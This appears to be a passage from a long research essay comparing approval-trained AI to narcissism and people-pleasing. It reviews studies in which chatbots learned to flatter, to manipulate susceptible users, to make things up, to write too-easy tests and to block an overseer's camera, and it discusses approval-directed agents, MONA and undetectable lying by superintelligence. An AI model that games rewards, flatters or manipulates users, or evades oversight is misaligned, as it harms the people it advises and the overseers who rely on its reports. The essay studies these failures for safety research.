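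*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of developing chatbots for a commercial service, describes a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and to skip it when the chatbot asked a useful question. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using predicted thumbs-up ratings as a direct training reward and kept them only to help rank candidate answers.

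These accounts, like OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, are better evidence of flattery and gaming the score than of deception. *Position* collects press reports of more serious harm, in which chatbots affirmed users' delusions for days or weeks and some users ended up in hospital or jail. One user asked for sanity checks, but the requests became part of the story the chatbot was helping to build. These cases can't establish whether training on approval was responsible, because nobody knows what a chatbot with different training would have told the same people.

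### Comparison with narcissistic exploitation

The studies rewarded different things, and few of them could tell whether anyone was better off.

| **Study** | **What earned the reward** | **Was welfare measured separately?** | **Did the behaviour spread?** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Approval | No, an AI judge rated the chatbot's behaviour | Often, to other tasks |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Approval | No, an AI judge rated the chatbot's behaviour | Not reported |
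| Wen and colleagues | Predicted approval, or passing easy tests | No, only accuracy | To new questions and human evaluators |
| Liang and colleagues | Immediate satisfaction | Yes, by how well purchases met needs | Weakly, to other roles |
| El and Zou | Sales, votes or engagement | No | To new products, candidates and news stories |
| Wei and colleagues | Changing a juror's mind | No | Yes, to selling houses and nutrition advice |
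| Han and colleagues | Hearts, helpfulness and safety | No, only helpfulness and safety scores | Cheerfulness appeared with real users |

The closest match to narcissistic exploitation is the chatbot that singled out 2% of its users. Like the people described in the alternative model of NPD, it responded selectively to others, using signs that a user was easily led because those signs predicted a good rating. Its reward did not penalize harm, so any tendency to avoid harm could only have come from earlier safety training.

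But this pattern doesn't require approval. Models rewarded for being believed or for making sales also learned to make things up, even though people can believe a prosecutor they dislike or buy from a company they have no feelings about. Any reward that a false statement can win can encourage deception. Clinicians diagnosing NPD also consider why someone exploits others, which an experiment that records only behaviour can't reveal.

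None of these studies shows that a model acquired a lasting desire to be admired. In the experiments with simulated users, conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, but it was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm. Nobody has yet shown a model learning to spend weeks making someone like Ines dependent on it. Behaviour that spreads to new tasks suggests something broader than a memorised reply, but it could still be a general habit of telling people what they want to hear.

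The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. This resembles how communal narcissists sincerely overrate their own helpfulness. However, the researchers point out that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

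A model that wanted admiration should seek it even in ways that training had never rewarded. For example, it might turn conversations towards its own merits or ask to work with more appreciative users. None of these experiments tested for such behaviour.

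## How well does narcissism fit as a template?

Felix's clients would recognise him in much of the research on narcissism, but he never boasts, never picks fights and thinks highly of everyone he meets. Whether narcissism is a good template for an approval-driven AGI depends on how much those differences matter, and on whether another kind of person resembles the AGI more closely.

### Where the likeness is strongest

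Narcissistic people watch others for signs of approval but care less about the people themselves. Jacobs (2022), in *The concept of Narcissistic Personality Disorder*, argues that people with NPD notice what others feel, but that whether it moves them depends on the situation, and often on whether showing concern would benefit them. They can also fake concern, which requires a fair understanding of what it looks like. Yet they depend heavily on how others see them, because they fear rejection and loss of status. Williams and colleagues' chatbot was similarly selective when it singled out susceptible users.

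The comparison also holds for charm. *It's not you, it's me* describes people high in grandiose narcissism as socially charming but oblivious to others' needs. Their arrogance tends to spoil that charm over time. Liang's shopping chatbot also lost its charm, but because it gave bad advice.

Some evidence also links narcissism to exploitation. In *Narcissistic and dependent traits and behavior in four archetypal 2-person, 2-choice games*, Reed, Cooke and colleagues (2024) had 1,137 people play one round of a game, supposedly with another participant online. In one game, the players had agreed to exchange goods in closed briefcases, and each could fill their briefcase or leave it empty. If both were honest, each earned 20 cents, but cheating an honest partner earned 30. Players who cheated averaged 11.3 out of 40 on a narcissism questionnaire, compared with 7.8 for honest players. However,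 the players were strangers who would never meet, so an approval-driven agent would also have had little reason to be honest.

Narcissism was also linked to selfish choices in two of the other three games. But when players first received a promise or a threat from their partner, the link was reliable in only one of eight comparisons. Outside the laboratory, *Coercive Control and Intimate Partner Violence* found a correlation of .18 between informants' ratings of narcissism and reports of coercive control, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in those reports. Isolating a partner, the tactic most like separating Ines from her friends, had no reliable link with exploitativeness.

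The comparison is attractive mainly because a wish for approval, combined with little concern for others, would explain the attentiveness, the charm and the exploitation. But the same wish would also lead an agent to do things that narcissistic people seldom do.

### Looking down on people or looking up to them

If Ines asked a narcissistic restaurateur about her café, he would probably talk about his own three restaurants to make her think he was superior, and she might leave feeling small. A sycophantic chatbot would instead flatter her by calling her a visionary.

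"Approval" covers both being admired and being found pleasant. Narcissism is associated mainly with the wish to be admired, as Mahadevan and colleagues found when they separated status from inclusion. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user admires a chatbot or finds it pleasant, and users seem to give one readily to a chatbot that admires them. Training on ratings therefore has no particular tendency to produce a system that wants to outrank its users.

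The difference may also come from a separate "drive to feel feared", which Byrnes proposes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* and which makes other people's submission rewarding. He connects this drive with dominance, the status people get by intimidating others, and connects the drive for approval with prestige, the status others give freely. If some of a narcissistic person's wish for superiority comes from the drive to feel feared, a programmer who gave an AGI only Approval Reward would leave that part out. The circuit for the drive to feel feared is as speculative as the one for approval.

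An approval-driven AI may look much more like a narcissist as it gains power. A chatbot depends on its users' goodwill, so it does well by praising them. A superintelligence that could remake its admirers, as Byrnes's pessimist imagines, would not need to praise anyone.

### Attacking critics or giving in to them

People with NPD may respond to criticism with contempt or a counterattack, while chatbots usually back down when users challenge them. *Living with pathological narcissism* cites a proposal that grandiosity itself makes people hostile when something threatens their grandiose self. An agent that wants only Ines's approval has no grandiose self to defend.

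Byrnes's theory also includes a reward for seeing enemies suffer and another for provoking them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says programmers can and should leave both out of an AGI. An agent without them would not enjoy revenge.

An approval-driven agent might still attack people if doing so pleased someone else. In a discussion with a reader about why people punish those who break social norms, Byrnes gives the example of Carol, who deeply admires Doris. If Doris prizes honesty and Ella tells a lie, Carol can impress Doris by getting angry with Ella, because everyone has learned that people get angry about things they care about. Similarly, the agent would give in when Ines criticised it, but if her friend said that the café would fail, it might tell Ines that the friend was jealous. This would look like narcissistic rivalry, but wounded pride would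 not be the cause.

An evaluator who tested only how the agent responds to criticism from its own user would miss its hostility towards critics whose approval doesn't matter to it, so the test should include such a critic.

### How much concern is left

The imagined agent has no concern for anyone's welfare, whereas narcissistic people have, on average, only slightly less empathy than others. Jacobs describes even diagnosed patients as having a reduced tendency to feel concern rather than none at all.

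Ritter's patients rated their concern about a fifth lower than healthy people did. For a rough calculation, suppose an adviser's weight on welfare were lower by the same proportion, 0.81 instead of 1, and his weight on approval stayed at 1. With the invented scores for Ines's café, he would still correct her, since 0.81 is above the two-thirds that correction requires. He would start manipulating her only if his weight on approval also rose above about 1.2. Ratings of concern aren't weights in a reward function, so the calculation can't predict how real patients would advise her. But it illustrates how a modest loss of concern could do much more harm in someone who also craves approval.

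Psychopathy comes closer to the agent's indifference, but it doesn't involve the same need for approval. Byrnes thinks that sociopaths feel little or no Approval Reward, and that they readily play for pity because it works and they don't mind being pitied. The imagined agent would want what a narcissistic person wants but care about others as little as a psychopath does, and no single diagnosis describes that combination well.

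### Other people who need approval

People who aren't narcissistic can also depend on others' good opinion. Sociotropy is an excessive need for approval and affection, and its everyday form is people-pleasing. According to *The Mental Health Implications of People‐Pleasing*, people-pleasers keep quiet about their own needs, go along with requests to protect themselves from rejection, and find it hard to say no.

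Today's chatbots behave more like people-pleasers than like narcissists. But some people-pleasers also agree to things because they are afraid of hurting or disappointing the other person. *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of Empathic Concern on Mental Health* links empathic concern to adapting too much to others. A people-pleaser might help Felix's client with the restaurant paperwork, as Felix did, and then lie awake worrying about her.

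Dependent personality disorder is an excessive need to be taken care of, which makes people submissive and clinging. Reed and colleagues also measured dependency as a trait. In one of their games, two people had quarrelled, and each could go to the other's house to apologise or wait at home for an apology. If only one went, the quarrel ended, and the one who apologised earned 20 cents while the one who waited earned 30. Among players who had received no message, those who set out to apologise scored 11.1 out of 24 on dependency, compared with 9.3 for those who waited. This fits the submissiveness in the diagnosis, but dependency made a reliable difference in only two of 12 comparisons, and chance alone would produce at least one about half the time.

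Dependent people also tend to turn distress inward. The review *Anaclitic-sociotropic and introjective-autonomic personality dimensions and depressive symptoms* links dependent personality to feelings of worthlessness, guilt and indecision. An AI could learn to apologise as often as a dependent person without having anything resembling guilt.

Histrionic personality disorder centres on attention-seeking. *Cross-walking personality disorder types to ICD-11 trait domains* links it to self-centredness, excitement-seeking and excessive, changeable emotion, though the associations are small to moderate and vary between studies. A system rewarded for holding people's attention might resemble this pattern more than the other personality disorders. A mild example is the chatbot that Han and colleagues trained too heavily on users' heart reactions, which kept signing off with love.

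The table compares these patterns with the imagined agent. The entries on flattery are mostly predictions, because researchers have rarely counted anyone's compliments.

| | **Flattery** | **Response to criticism** | **Concern for others** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grandiose narcissism** | Little, except towards people worth impressing | Contempt or attack | Somewhat reduced |
| **Vulnerable narcissism** | Some, in those who are eager to please | Shame, withdrawal, anger | Somewhat reduced |
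| **People-pleasing** | A lot | Agreement and apology | Often real, mixed with fear of rejection |
| **Dependent personality** | A lot, towards whoever provides support | Submission and self-blame | Present, but may come second to keeping support |
| **Histrionic personality** | Some, as part of a performance | Emotional display | Self-centred but sociable |
| **Approval-driven agent** | As much as wins approval | Whatever wins approval back | None |

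In real people, the interpersonal problems linked to different personality disorders overlap. *Interpersonal Problems as Mediators of the Association Between Personality Disorders* compared two groups of disorders, one including narcissistic and histrionic personality and the other including dependent personality. The first group was most strongly associated with being domineering (.58) and vindictive (.55). The second was most strongly associated with being overly accommodating (.54) and unassertive (.50), but it was also moderately associated with being domineering and vindictive.

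Vulnerable narcissism also overlaps with people-pleasing. Psychologists often place social behaviour on a chart of dominance and warmth. *Narcissism on interpersonal circumplex model* describes work by Pincus and colleagues in which aspects of vulnerable narcissism fell in three of the chart's four quadrants. One of these quadrants, which researchers call "exploitable", combines warmth with submissiveness.

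People-pleasing is therefore the better template for an approval-driven agent's manner, but it could falsely reassure a designer. We tend to forgive people-pleasers because we assume they mean well, and often they do. Narcissism is useful as a template mainly because it doesn't lead us to assume good intentions.

### Swings between good and bad

Byrnes has suggested two explanations of NPD, neither of which begins with a lack of sympathy. The earlier one appears in the last part of his series on valence, *“Valence Disorders” in Mental Health & Personality*. Valence is how good or bad a thought seems to the person having it. In his account, the brain discards a thought with negative valence and tries another, but keeps a thought with positive valence and acts on it if it is a plan.

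If almost every thought had negative valence, a person would reject even "I'm going to get out of bed", which Byrnes thinks looks a lot like depression. If almost every thought had positive valence, every passing plan would seem brilliant, as in mania. He suggests that NPD could result when most thoughts seem either very good or very bad.

Other people would then seem either wonderful or terrible, and the same friend might switch from one to the other from one month to the next, a pattern that clinicians call splitting. Someone who judged people this way would assume that others judged him the same way, so he would take a colleague's faint smile as adoration and her faint frown as disgust. On this account, people with NPD have an ordinary drive for admiration, but the signals that feed it are unusually strong.

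The idea fits patients who dismiss people as losers as soon as they stop being supportive. It fits less well with Geukes and colleagues' finding that people who court admiration have fairly steady self-esteem. A possible reason, according to Byrnes, is that people with NPD score no higher than others on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory. If so, many experiments on charm and popularity reveal little about patients. He also suspects that NPD may include several conditions that are only superficially alike, and says he has no idea what would cause the swings in valence.

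### Approval turned up

Byrnes offered his other explanation in a comment under a 2025 essay on social drives. He guesses that NPD comes mainly from unusually strong bodily arousal in response to other people's attention, such as eye contact. Arousal multiplies Approval Reward, so every sign of approval or disapproval would count for more. NPD would then involve stronger Approval Reward without any change in sympathy.

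He has low confidence in this idea, and in the same exchange he mentions that he had not heard of the distinction between overt and covert narcissism, which roughly matches that between grandiose and vulnerable. *The interplay among narcissistic vulnerability, interpersonal sensitivity, and metacognitive integration* offers him some indirect support. In a study of 287 patients with NPD, narcissistic vulnerability was the feature most central to the network of symptoms and traits, followed by sensitivity in dealings with others. But the study measured patients at only one point in time, so it can't show that sensitivity came first. It also didn't measure arousal in response to attention, which is what the theory is about. Zhou and colleagues' finding of blunted responses still counts against the theory.

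The two rewards share a circuit, so stronger arousal might increase both. Suppose a person has 10 encounters a day with people who are paying attention to them and 30 with people who aren't, and everyone's feelings are equally strong. The invented numbers below show the total reward from each source, good or bad.

| | **Arousal when receiving attention** | **Arousal otherwise** | **Approval Reward** | **Sympathy Reward** | **Approval's share** |
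|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical person** | 1 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| **Stronger arousal throughout** | 2 | 2 | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| **Stronger arousal only when receiving attention** | 4 | 1 | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| **Weaker arousal except when receiving attention** | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 63% |

Uniformly stronger arousal doesn't change the balance, but a single circuit can favour approval if arousal depends on receiving attention. The third row shows Byrnes's guess about NPD, and the fourth shows his imagined example, Phoebe.

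Someone in the third row would feel as much sympathy as anyone else, but the wish for approval would often outweigh it. That doesn't explain why Ritter's patients reported less concern than healthy people. Phoebe would feel less sympathy and so report less concern, but Byrnes's theory of NPD isn't about people like her. In a footnote to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he even predicts that people with generally low arousal will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, though he hadn't checked this. Measuring patients' arousal when someone makes eye contact and when they notice a stranger across the room would help tell the two cases apart.

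Sympathy could also start at full strength and then fail to operate. *Social drives 1* lists several ways this can happen, including seeing the other person as an enemy, as unimportant or as hardly a person at all. Splitting would lead narcissists to see some people as enemies. Strong feelings can also make people avoid whatever causes them. Byrnes compared this to litter in a park, where you might pick up one piece but would go and sit somewhere else if there were a whole dumpster's worth. Someone overwhelmed by other people's distress may learn to shut it out, which looks from the outside like not caring.

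These additions make the theory fit the patients better but also harder to refute, because strong arousal can now either increase or reduce concern. A programmer, by contrast, can simply give approval any weight in the source code and leave sympathy out. That separates the two more cleanly than the evidence suggests they are separated in people with narcissistic personality.

### Flat tyres

After working out his valence theory, Byrnes lost much of his interest in personality disorders. He suspects, though he allows that he could be wrong, that disorders such as NPD reveal little about the mechanisms behind human social instincts. He compares this to a flat tyre, which stops a car but doesn't teach you much about how its engine works.

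Another reason for caution, also from his essay, is that symptoms can occur together by accident. Dopamine helps to carry valence signals, and in another part of the brain it helps to control a hormone involved in breastfeeding. In some mothers these two roles seem to interfere, and they feel a wave of misery as their milk begins to flow, even though breastfeeding doesn't require misery. Low concern and a need for admiration might also occur together in NPD by accident, in which case an AGI could have either one without the other.

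A template can help predict failures even if it doesn't explain them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes sees an advantage in following human templates because people can then draw on human experience to think of what might go wrong. He has ordinary human drives in mind, but people can draw on their experience with narcissists in the same way.

Predictions from a template are most reliable when the new case closely resembles the old ones. An approval-driven AGI would have no childhood, no body and perhaps no rivals, so we should trust the comparison with narcissistic people only where a prediction follows from the desire for approval itself. Boasting, envy and rage at critics seem to depend on other traits of narcissistic people, so there is little reason to expect them in an AGI.

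The comparison with narcissism still supports a claim about conflicts between pleasing people and helping them. An agent that cares more about a person's opinion of it than about her welfare will study her reactions, give her what she likes when something else would be better for her, and take most advantage of people who are easy to please. Narcissism makes this more believable because narcissistic people can be charming and understand how others feel while caring less about them. We can't infer from this whether any particular AI has such a motive.

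## Can an approval reward be made safe?

Most people who want approval don't behave like Felix. Wanting their friends to think well of them is part of why they keep promises and admit mistakes. Byrnes therefore hopes to use something like Approval Reward in an AGI. He isn't claiming that this is definitely a great plan, as he says in the comments under *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*.

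### Pride

Byrnes explains in *Social drives 2* (2025) how a wish for approval could turn into pride. Impressing a friend in person is rewarding. Imagining that the friend is impressed is less rewarding, but the reward is immediate and takes no effort, so people get into the habit of imagining it. He guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. If your friends like baggy jeans, for example, you feel a little proud when you wear yours, even if none of them can see you.

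The habit also affects which desires people regard as their own. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers, she will think of walking as what she really wants and reading as a weakness. Byrnes thinks the same process determines what people use willpower for and how they would change themselves if they could.

An approval reward could make an AGI easier to correct. An agent that wants only to cure cancer has a reason to resist reprogramming, because it is less likely to find the cure if someone changes its goals. Byrnes's essay contrasts this with people, who are often happy for their goals to change if their friends would admire the change. He also attributes respect for other people's preferences to Approval Reward. Christiano remarked that normal people who were trying to help some creatures would try something else if the creatures really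 disliked the help. An AGI that shared this attitude would not force its help on anyone.

But pride leads to good conduct only if the norms behind it are good, and people can take pride in being ruthless as well as in being honest. They also copy some people and not others. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. An AGI's conduct would likewise depend on whom it admired, so its programmers would have to make it admire the right people.

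### Present approval and future approval

In Byrnes's example, pride stops Alex from tricking Hugh. The trick would impress the real Hugh later, but Alex now imagines him objecting to the plan.

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes connects this with a puzzle that the researcher Abram Demski had discussed. Suppose an agent has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. If the agent aims to make the function produce a high number, it will rewrite the function. If it instead uses its current function to judge the plan of rewriting, the plan scores badly, because rewriting achieves nothing that the function currently counts as good. Demski suggested that human approval works in the same way. An agent that wants a person to rate it highly has a reason to manipulate her, but an agent that asks how she would rate the plan today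 does not, because she doesn't want to be manipulated.

In Christiano's version, which Arbital reproduces, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself, so he can oversee many Arthurs even while he is away.

The table applies both approaches to Ines and her café. The first column repeats the earlier approval scores, and the second gives invented scores for how she would rate each plan today if someone described it to her.

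| | **Approval the plan would win** | **Ines's approval of the plan now** |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactful correction** | 6 | 7 |
| **Flattery** | 9 | 3 |
| **Manipulation into dependence** | 20 | 0 |

An agent that maximises future approval manipulates Ines, while an approval-directed agent corrects her. But the correction depends on Ines wanting the truth. If she would rather hear that her plan is brilliant, and would say so when asked, flattery might score 8 in the second column and the approval-directed agent would flatter her. Hardly anyone would agree in advance to lose their friends, so judging plans by present approval should protect people better against manipulation than against flattery.

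Hugh's ratings also have to reflect what is at stake. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether it will collapse. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 for driving onto a collapsing bridge, the expected rating for driving is

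0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

and Arthur stays put.

Christiano thinks that mistakes in such a system would do limited damage. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would merely do careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it with all its ability. The drawback is that Arthur takes only actions that look good to Hugh. In chess, he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which is a handicap if Arthur is the better player. Christiano hopes to reduce this handicap by giving Hugh more time and help.

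Byrnes is sceptical of Christiano's methods for building such agents and cites two unsolved problems from Demski. People consider several plans a second, or millions a year, and nobody could inspect that many for an AGI. The agent would have to consult a learned imitation of its supervisor, which might be wrong. An AGI inventing new technology would also use concepts that its supervisor had never encountered, so the imitation would have no basis for approving or rejecting its plans. One commenter suggests rewarding the agent for explanations that the imitation can follow. That might help, but it would also reward false explanations that are easy to follow.

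Another commenter asks what would correct imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replies that he has no plan for building a safe AGI. He thinks it is enough for now that some people act on pride even when they expect those they love to despise them for it, because this shows that a brain can work that way. That is a fair defence of studying pride, but drift is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it. The patient who expected everybody to admire his unwritten solution to global warming also relied on imagined approval, and it didn't depend on whether he had done the work.

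Training a model on people's ratings may not produce an approval-directed agent. Christiano warns that if developers search for agents by testing their behaviour, the ones that win the most approval in tests may not seek it elsewhere. He compares them to humans, who often prefer not to have children even though evolution selected them for having children.

### Rewarding plans before their results

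Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related idea at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for the rewards that follow it later as well as for the immediate one. An agent could therefore learn to spend three conversations making Ines dependent for the sake of what it would earn in the fourth. MONA ignores the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's opinion:

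ordinary training: reward now + later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be

An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but it learns only plans in which each step makes sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program. The more of those tests the program passed, the more reward the model earned. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, as judged by independent tests. In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. An agent that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that it could push both into the hole for more reward, but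 the MONA agent did not block the camera.

These demonstrations are small. The programming task had only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. They also accept that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because flattery takes only one step. In the earlier example, manipulating Ines earned the agent 5 points in each of the first three conversations and 20 in each one after that. Under MONA, the 20s no longer count. The first manipulative conversation earns 5 plus whatever the overseer awards for discouraging Ines from seeing her friends, which is presumably very little. But flattery still earns 9 and correction 6, so the agent flatters her unless the overseer penalizes it. The agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about an action's consequences.

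MONA has a drawback similar to the one Christiano described, since an overseer may reject a good action that looks like a mistake. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, whose risks they think are still small enough to handle by monitoring.

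### Would honesty survive if nobody could catch the agent?

In Byrnes's written debate, a pessimist and an optimist discuss whether an AGI would still take pride in its honesty once it was far more powerful than anyone around it, assuming programmers had managed to give it that pride in the first place.

The pessimist cites Byrnes's own conscience as evidence. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feels ashamed. He can picture this because it could happen. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever discover, so it would find getting caught too absurd to imagine, and nothing would hold it back. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another. The pessimist adds that people start behaving in strange or harmful ways when they have no social contact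 or have unchecked power over others.

The optimist looks more closely at the same conscience. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet when he is confident that he is right, he hardly minds disagreeing with someone in public, even if he knows that person will think less of him. If he simply feared disapproval, the disagreement should bother him more than the lie. He seems to care about being honest and correct, and to dislike failing at that even in private. The optimist also points out that people try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character without trying to brainwash that figure into approving of them. Lee Kuan Yew, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble through decades in power in Singapore.

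The optimist explains Byrnes's feelings better, but Byrnes considers himself more scrupulous than most people, and Lee's power was never absolute. Batson's coin-flip experiments suggest a further problem. Participants who flipped the coin favoured themselves anyway, yet thought they had acted more morally than those who didn't flip it, so perhaps flipping it was enough to satisfy their pride in being fair. An AGI that was proud of its honesty might similarly find a reason why a particular lie didn't count. The bias disappeared when participants faced a mirror. This fits the optimist's view that people's own standards can keep them honest, but suggests that they also have to pay attention to those standards.

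Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way. He doesn't think caution could replace them. A commenter proposes making AIs risk-averse, so that they would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes replies that an AI has little reason to care about our payments once it can earn its own income. And a ruthless agent that is merely afraid of getting caught can wait until it has a better plan.

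Byrnes points out that a purely selfish agent could get any benefit that Approval Reward brings by acting as if it had the reward whenever that served its interests. Watching an agent behave well would therefore not show whether an approval reward had made it safe.

### Pride from the agent's own interests

Byrnes suspects that the right way to acquire such motives starts with something the agent already enjoys. In his example, Bob becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In what Byrnes calls the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities think wine is wonderful, so he takes it up to be like them. In the "desire-first" route, Bob already loves drinking wine. When he comes across people who talk passionately about it, he finds them exciting and starts to admire them. He then feels proud of being a connoisseur because the people he now admires would think well of it.

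An AGI's equivalent of loving wine would be disliking confusion and delighting in understanding. An agent with this drive might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same, which is how Byrnes explains his own scrupulousness. The drive would not be enough without the pride, because any agent with a goal benefits from understanding the world but may prefer to keep what it learns to itself.

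Byrnes has less trust in the person-first route, because the programmers could choose whom the AGI admires but not how it would try to win that person's approval. If it admired Hugh, it would probably learn to seem honest to him. Byrnes thinks trying to be helpful would not fix this, because most people don't consider it kind or helpful to keep arguing with someone who wants to drop the subject. He would prefer a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", which would tell Ines that her café is going to fail and bring it up again the next day.

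Byrnes asks whether narcissism draws him to the idea of an AGI in his own likeness. He decides that the appeal is mostly the comfort of the familiar, and says he has plenty of faults he would not want to copy. His other doubts are more serious. He suspects that enthusiasm for a subject can turn into pride in sharing it through some sort of "cross-talk" between thoughts, but he doesn't know how this works. He also admits that nobody who knew about algorithms but not about humans would propose such a convoluted way to make a machine honest. The pessimist in his discussion doubts that this method would remain stable in an agent that could modify itself.

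A commenter wonders how a truth-seeking AGI would choose what to investigate, since people's choices may depend on subconsciously calculating status. Byrnes answers that the AGI should have some long-term goals, as long as it also cares about other things. He would also keep some desire for real people's approval in the AGI, because he thinks it encourages respect for democratic fairness, even though it also encourages sycophancy.

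However, an honest agent may still not care about people's welfare, just as a doctor can love getting the diagnosis right but care little about the patient. An agent that told Ines the truth because it hated confusion would give her accurate advice whenever she asked, but it would have no particular reason to notice that she was about to lose her house.

### Adding concern

Sympathy Reward would give the agent a reason to care how Ines feels. Byrnes thinks that Sympathy Reward alone would be disastrous in a superintelligence, which might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with something that feels more pleasure than people do. He regards these outcomes as better than some possible futures, but still a dreadful waste.

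Byrnes argues that Approval Reward makes humans respect what others want. He would therefore give an AGI both this reward and a sympathy reward. Sympathy would make it care about people who will never thank it, but sympathy alone might lead it to force happiness on people who object. A wish for approval would stop it from doing that.

Nobody knows how strong each reward should be. Byrnes's optimist argues that some setting must work. An overwhelmingly strong Sympathy Reward leads to the heroin drips, and a vanishingly weak one has no effect, so there should be a range in between where it matters without overriding everything else. The pessimist rightly replies that this argument isn't conclusive. An agent in that range might still do the wrong thing for other reasons, and the range might move. In the formula for Ines's café, the weight on welfare needed to keep the agent honest rose as the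 agent got better at manipulation. Similarly, a balance that worked for a weak AGI could fail for a strong one.

The pessimist also worries that an AGI that wanted universal bliss but respected social norms could gradually shift those norms until people welcomed the drips. The optimist thinks that an AGI that was proud of respecting people would notice where its behaviour was leading and disapprove. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single AGI could foresee the result of its own influence. For this to work, the agent's pride would have to cover its influence over decades as well as its conduct in each conversation. Asking people today whether they want to end up on the drips would be a useful check, provided the agent described that outcome honestly.

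The agent also needs to feel sympathy for the right things. People respond automatically to faces, voices and ways of moving, but they disagree about borderline cases, such as whether flies' feelings matter. An AGI might regard humans as we regard bacteria, or it might use resources trying to make teddy bears happy. Byrnes thinks that people also unconsciously decide whether to empathise with someone or withhold empathy, partly according to which feels better. An AGI that copied this habit would be able to respond to another person's distress but often wouldn't, as Hepper and colleagues' experiments suggest is true of narcissistic people.

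Building Sympathy Reward would be difficult too. Programmers would have to find the AGI's own concepts of human emotions within everything it had learned, so that the reward function could respond to them. Byrnes thinks a complete account of human emotions would help, but there isn't one, and he doesn't know how to get one soon.

### Rewarding advice after its results

Developers can't yet write either reward into a language model, but they can change when people rate it. Liang and colleagues trained one shopping chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after simulated outcomes. Users of the second chatbot regretted fewer purchases, and their satisfaction barely changed when they learned how those purchases had turned out (from 3.69 to 3.71 out of 5). Users scored 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable one. Those with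 the second chatbot averaged 0.43, while those with the first averaged slightly below zero.

Users' immediate satisfaction was also reliably related to how well they had done, but only with the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes. Satisfaction is therefore better evidence of good advice when a chatbot hasn't learned to please users by other means.

Some of the improvement spread beyond shopping, but the effect was small. On a general test, a measure of sycophancy rose from 68.5% to 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and fell to 66.7% after training with simulated outcomes. A developer worried about flattery in personal advice could not rely on training a model to sell products honestly.

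Even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to raise false hopes, but the chatbot will still learn the simulation's mistakes. If the simulation wrongly predicts that board-game cafés will thrive, the chatbot will sincerely recommend opening one.

In the study with real people, buyers found out whether their product was suitable, but those who bought nothing learned nothing more. These ratings would therefore expose bad purchases but not missed opportunities. If an agent wrongly talked Ines out of opening a good café, she would never see the profits and might thank it for saving her from ruin. A simulation could show her how the café would have done, and Liang and colleagues also trained a version in which the rater had full information.

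Another objection, from Farquhar and colleagues, is that once ratings depend on results, an agent can gain by arranging the results over several steps. In one of their tasks, an agent summarised loan applications and then decided on them, and was not supposed to consider nationality. When they scored each summary by the decision a second, fixed model made from it, the agent learned to write summaries that let nationality affect the outcome. They therefore want overseers to judge beforehand whether a plan seems good, and to deal with flattery in other ways.

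Rating the agent after the café closes discourages flattery, but it may encourage the agent to make sure that Ines blames the landlord. Rating each step in advance discourages the long campaign but not flattery. A compromise might be for overseers to study how similar advice turned out for other people, then rate the agent's advice before anyone knows its results. They would be better at recognising bad advice, and the agent could not improve its rating by interfering with what happened next.

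### Measuring welfare

*Position* goes further and proposes that companies offer at least one opt-in mode trained for people's long-term well-being. Users would also pick a role for the model. A "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with them and a "coach" challenges them. Ines might want a concierge to lay out her menu and a coach to read her business plan.

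The proposal is partly about harm that builds up over many answers. Suppose a user keeps asking whether someone who hasn't replied is still interested in them. Saying once that the other person is probably busy is harmless, but saying it every night for two months may keep the user from facing the truth, even though each reply would get a good rating.

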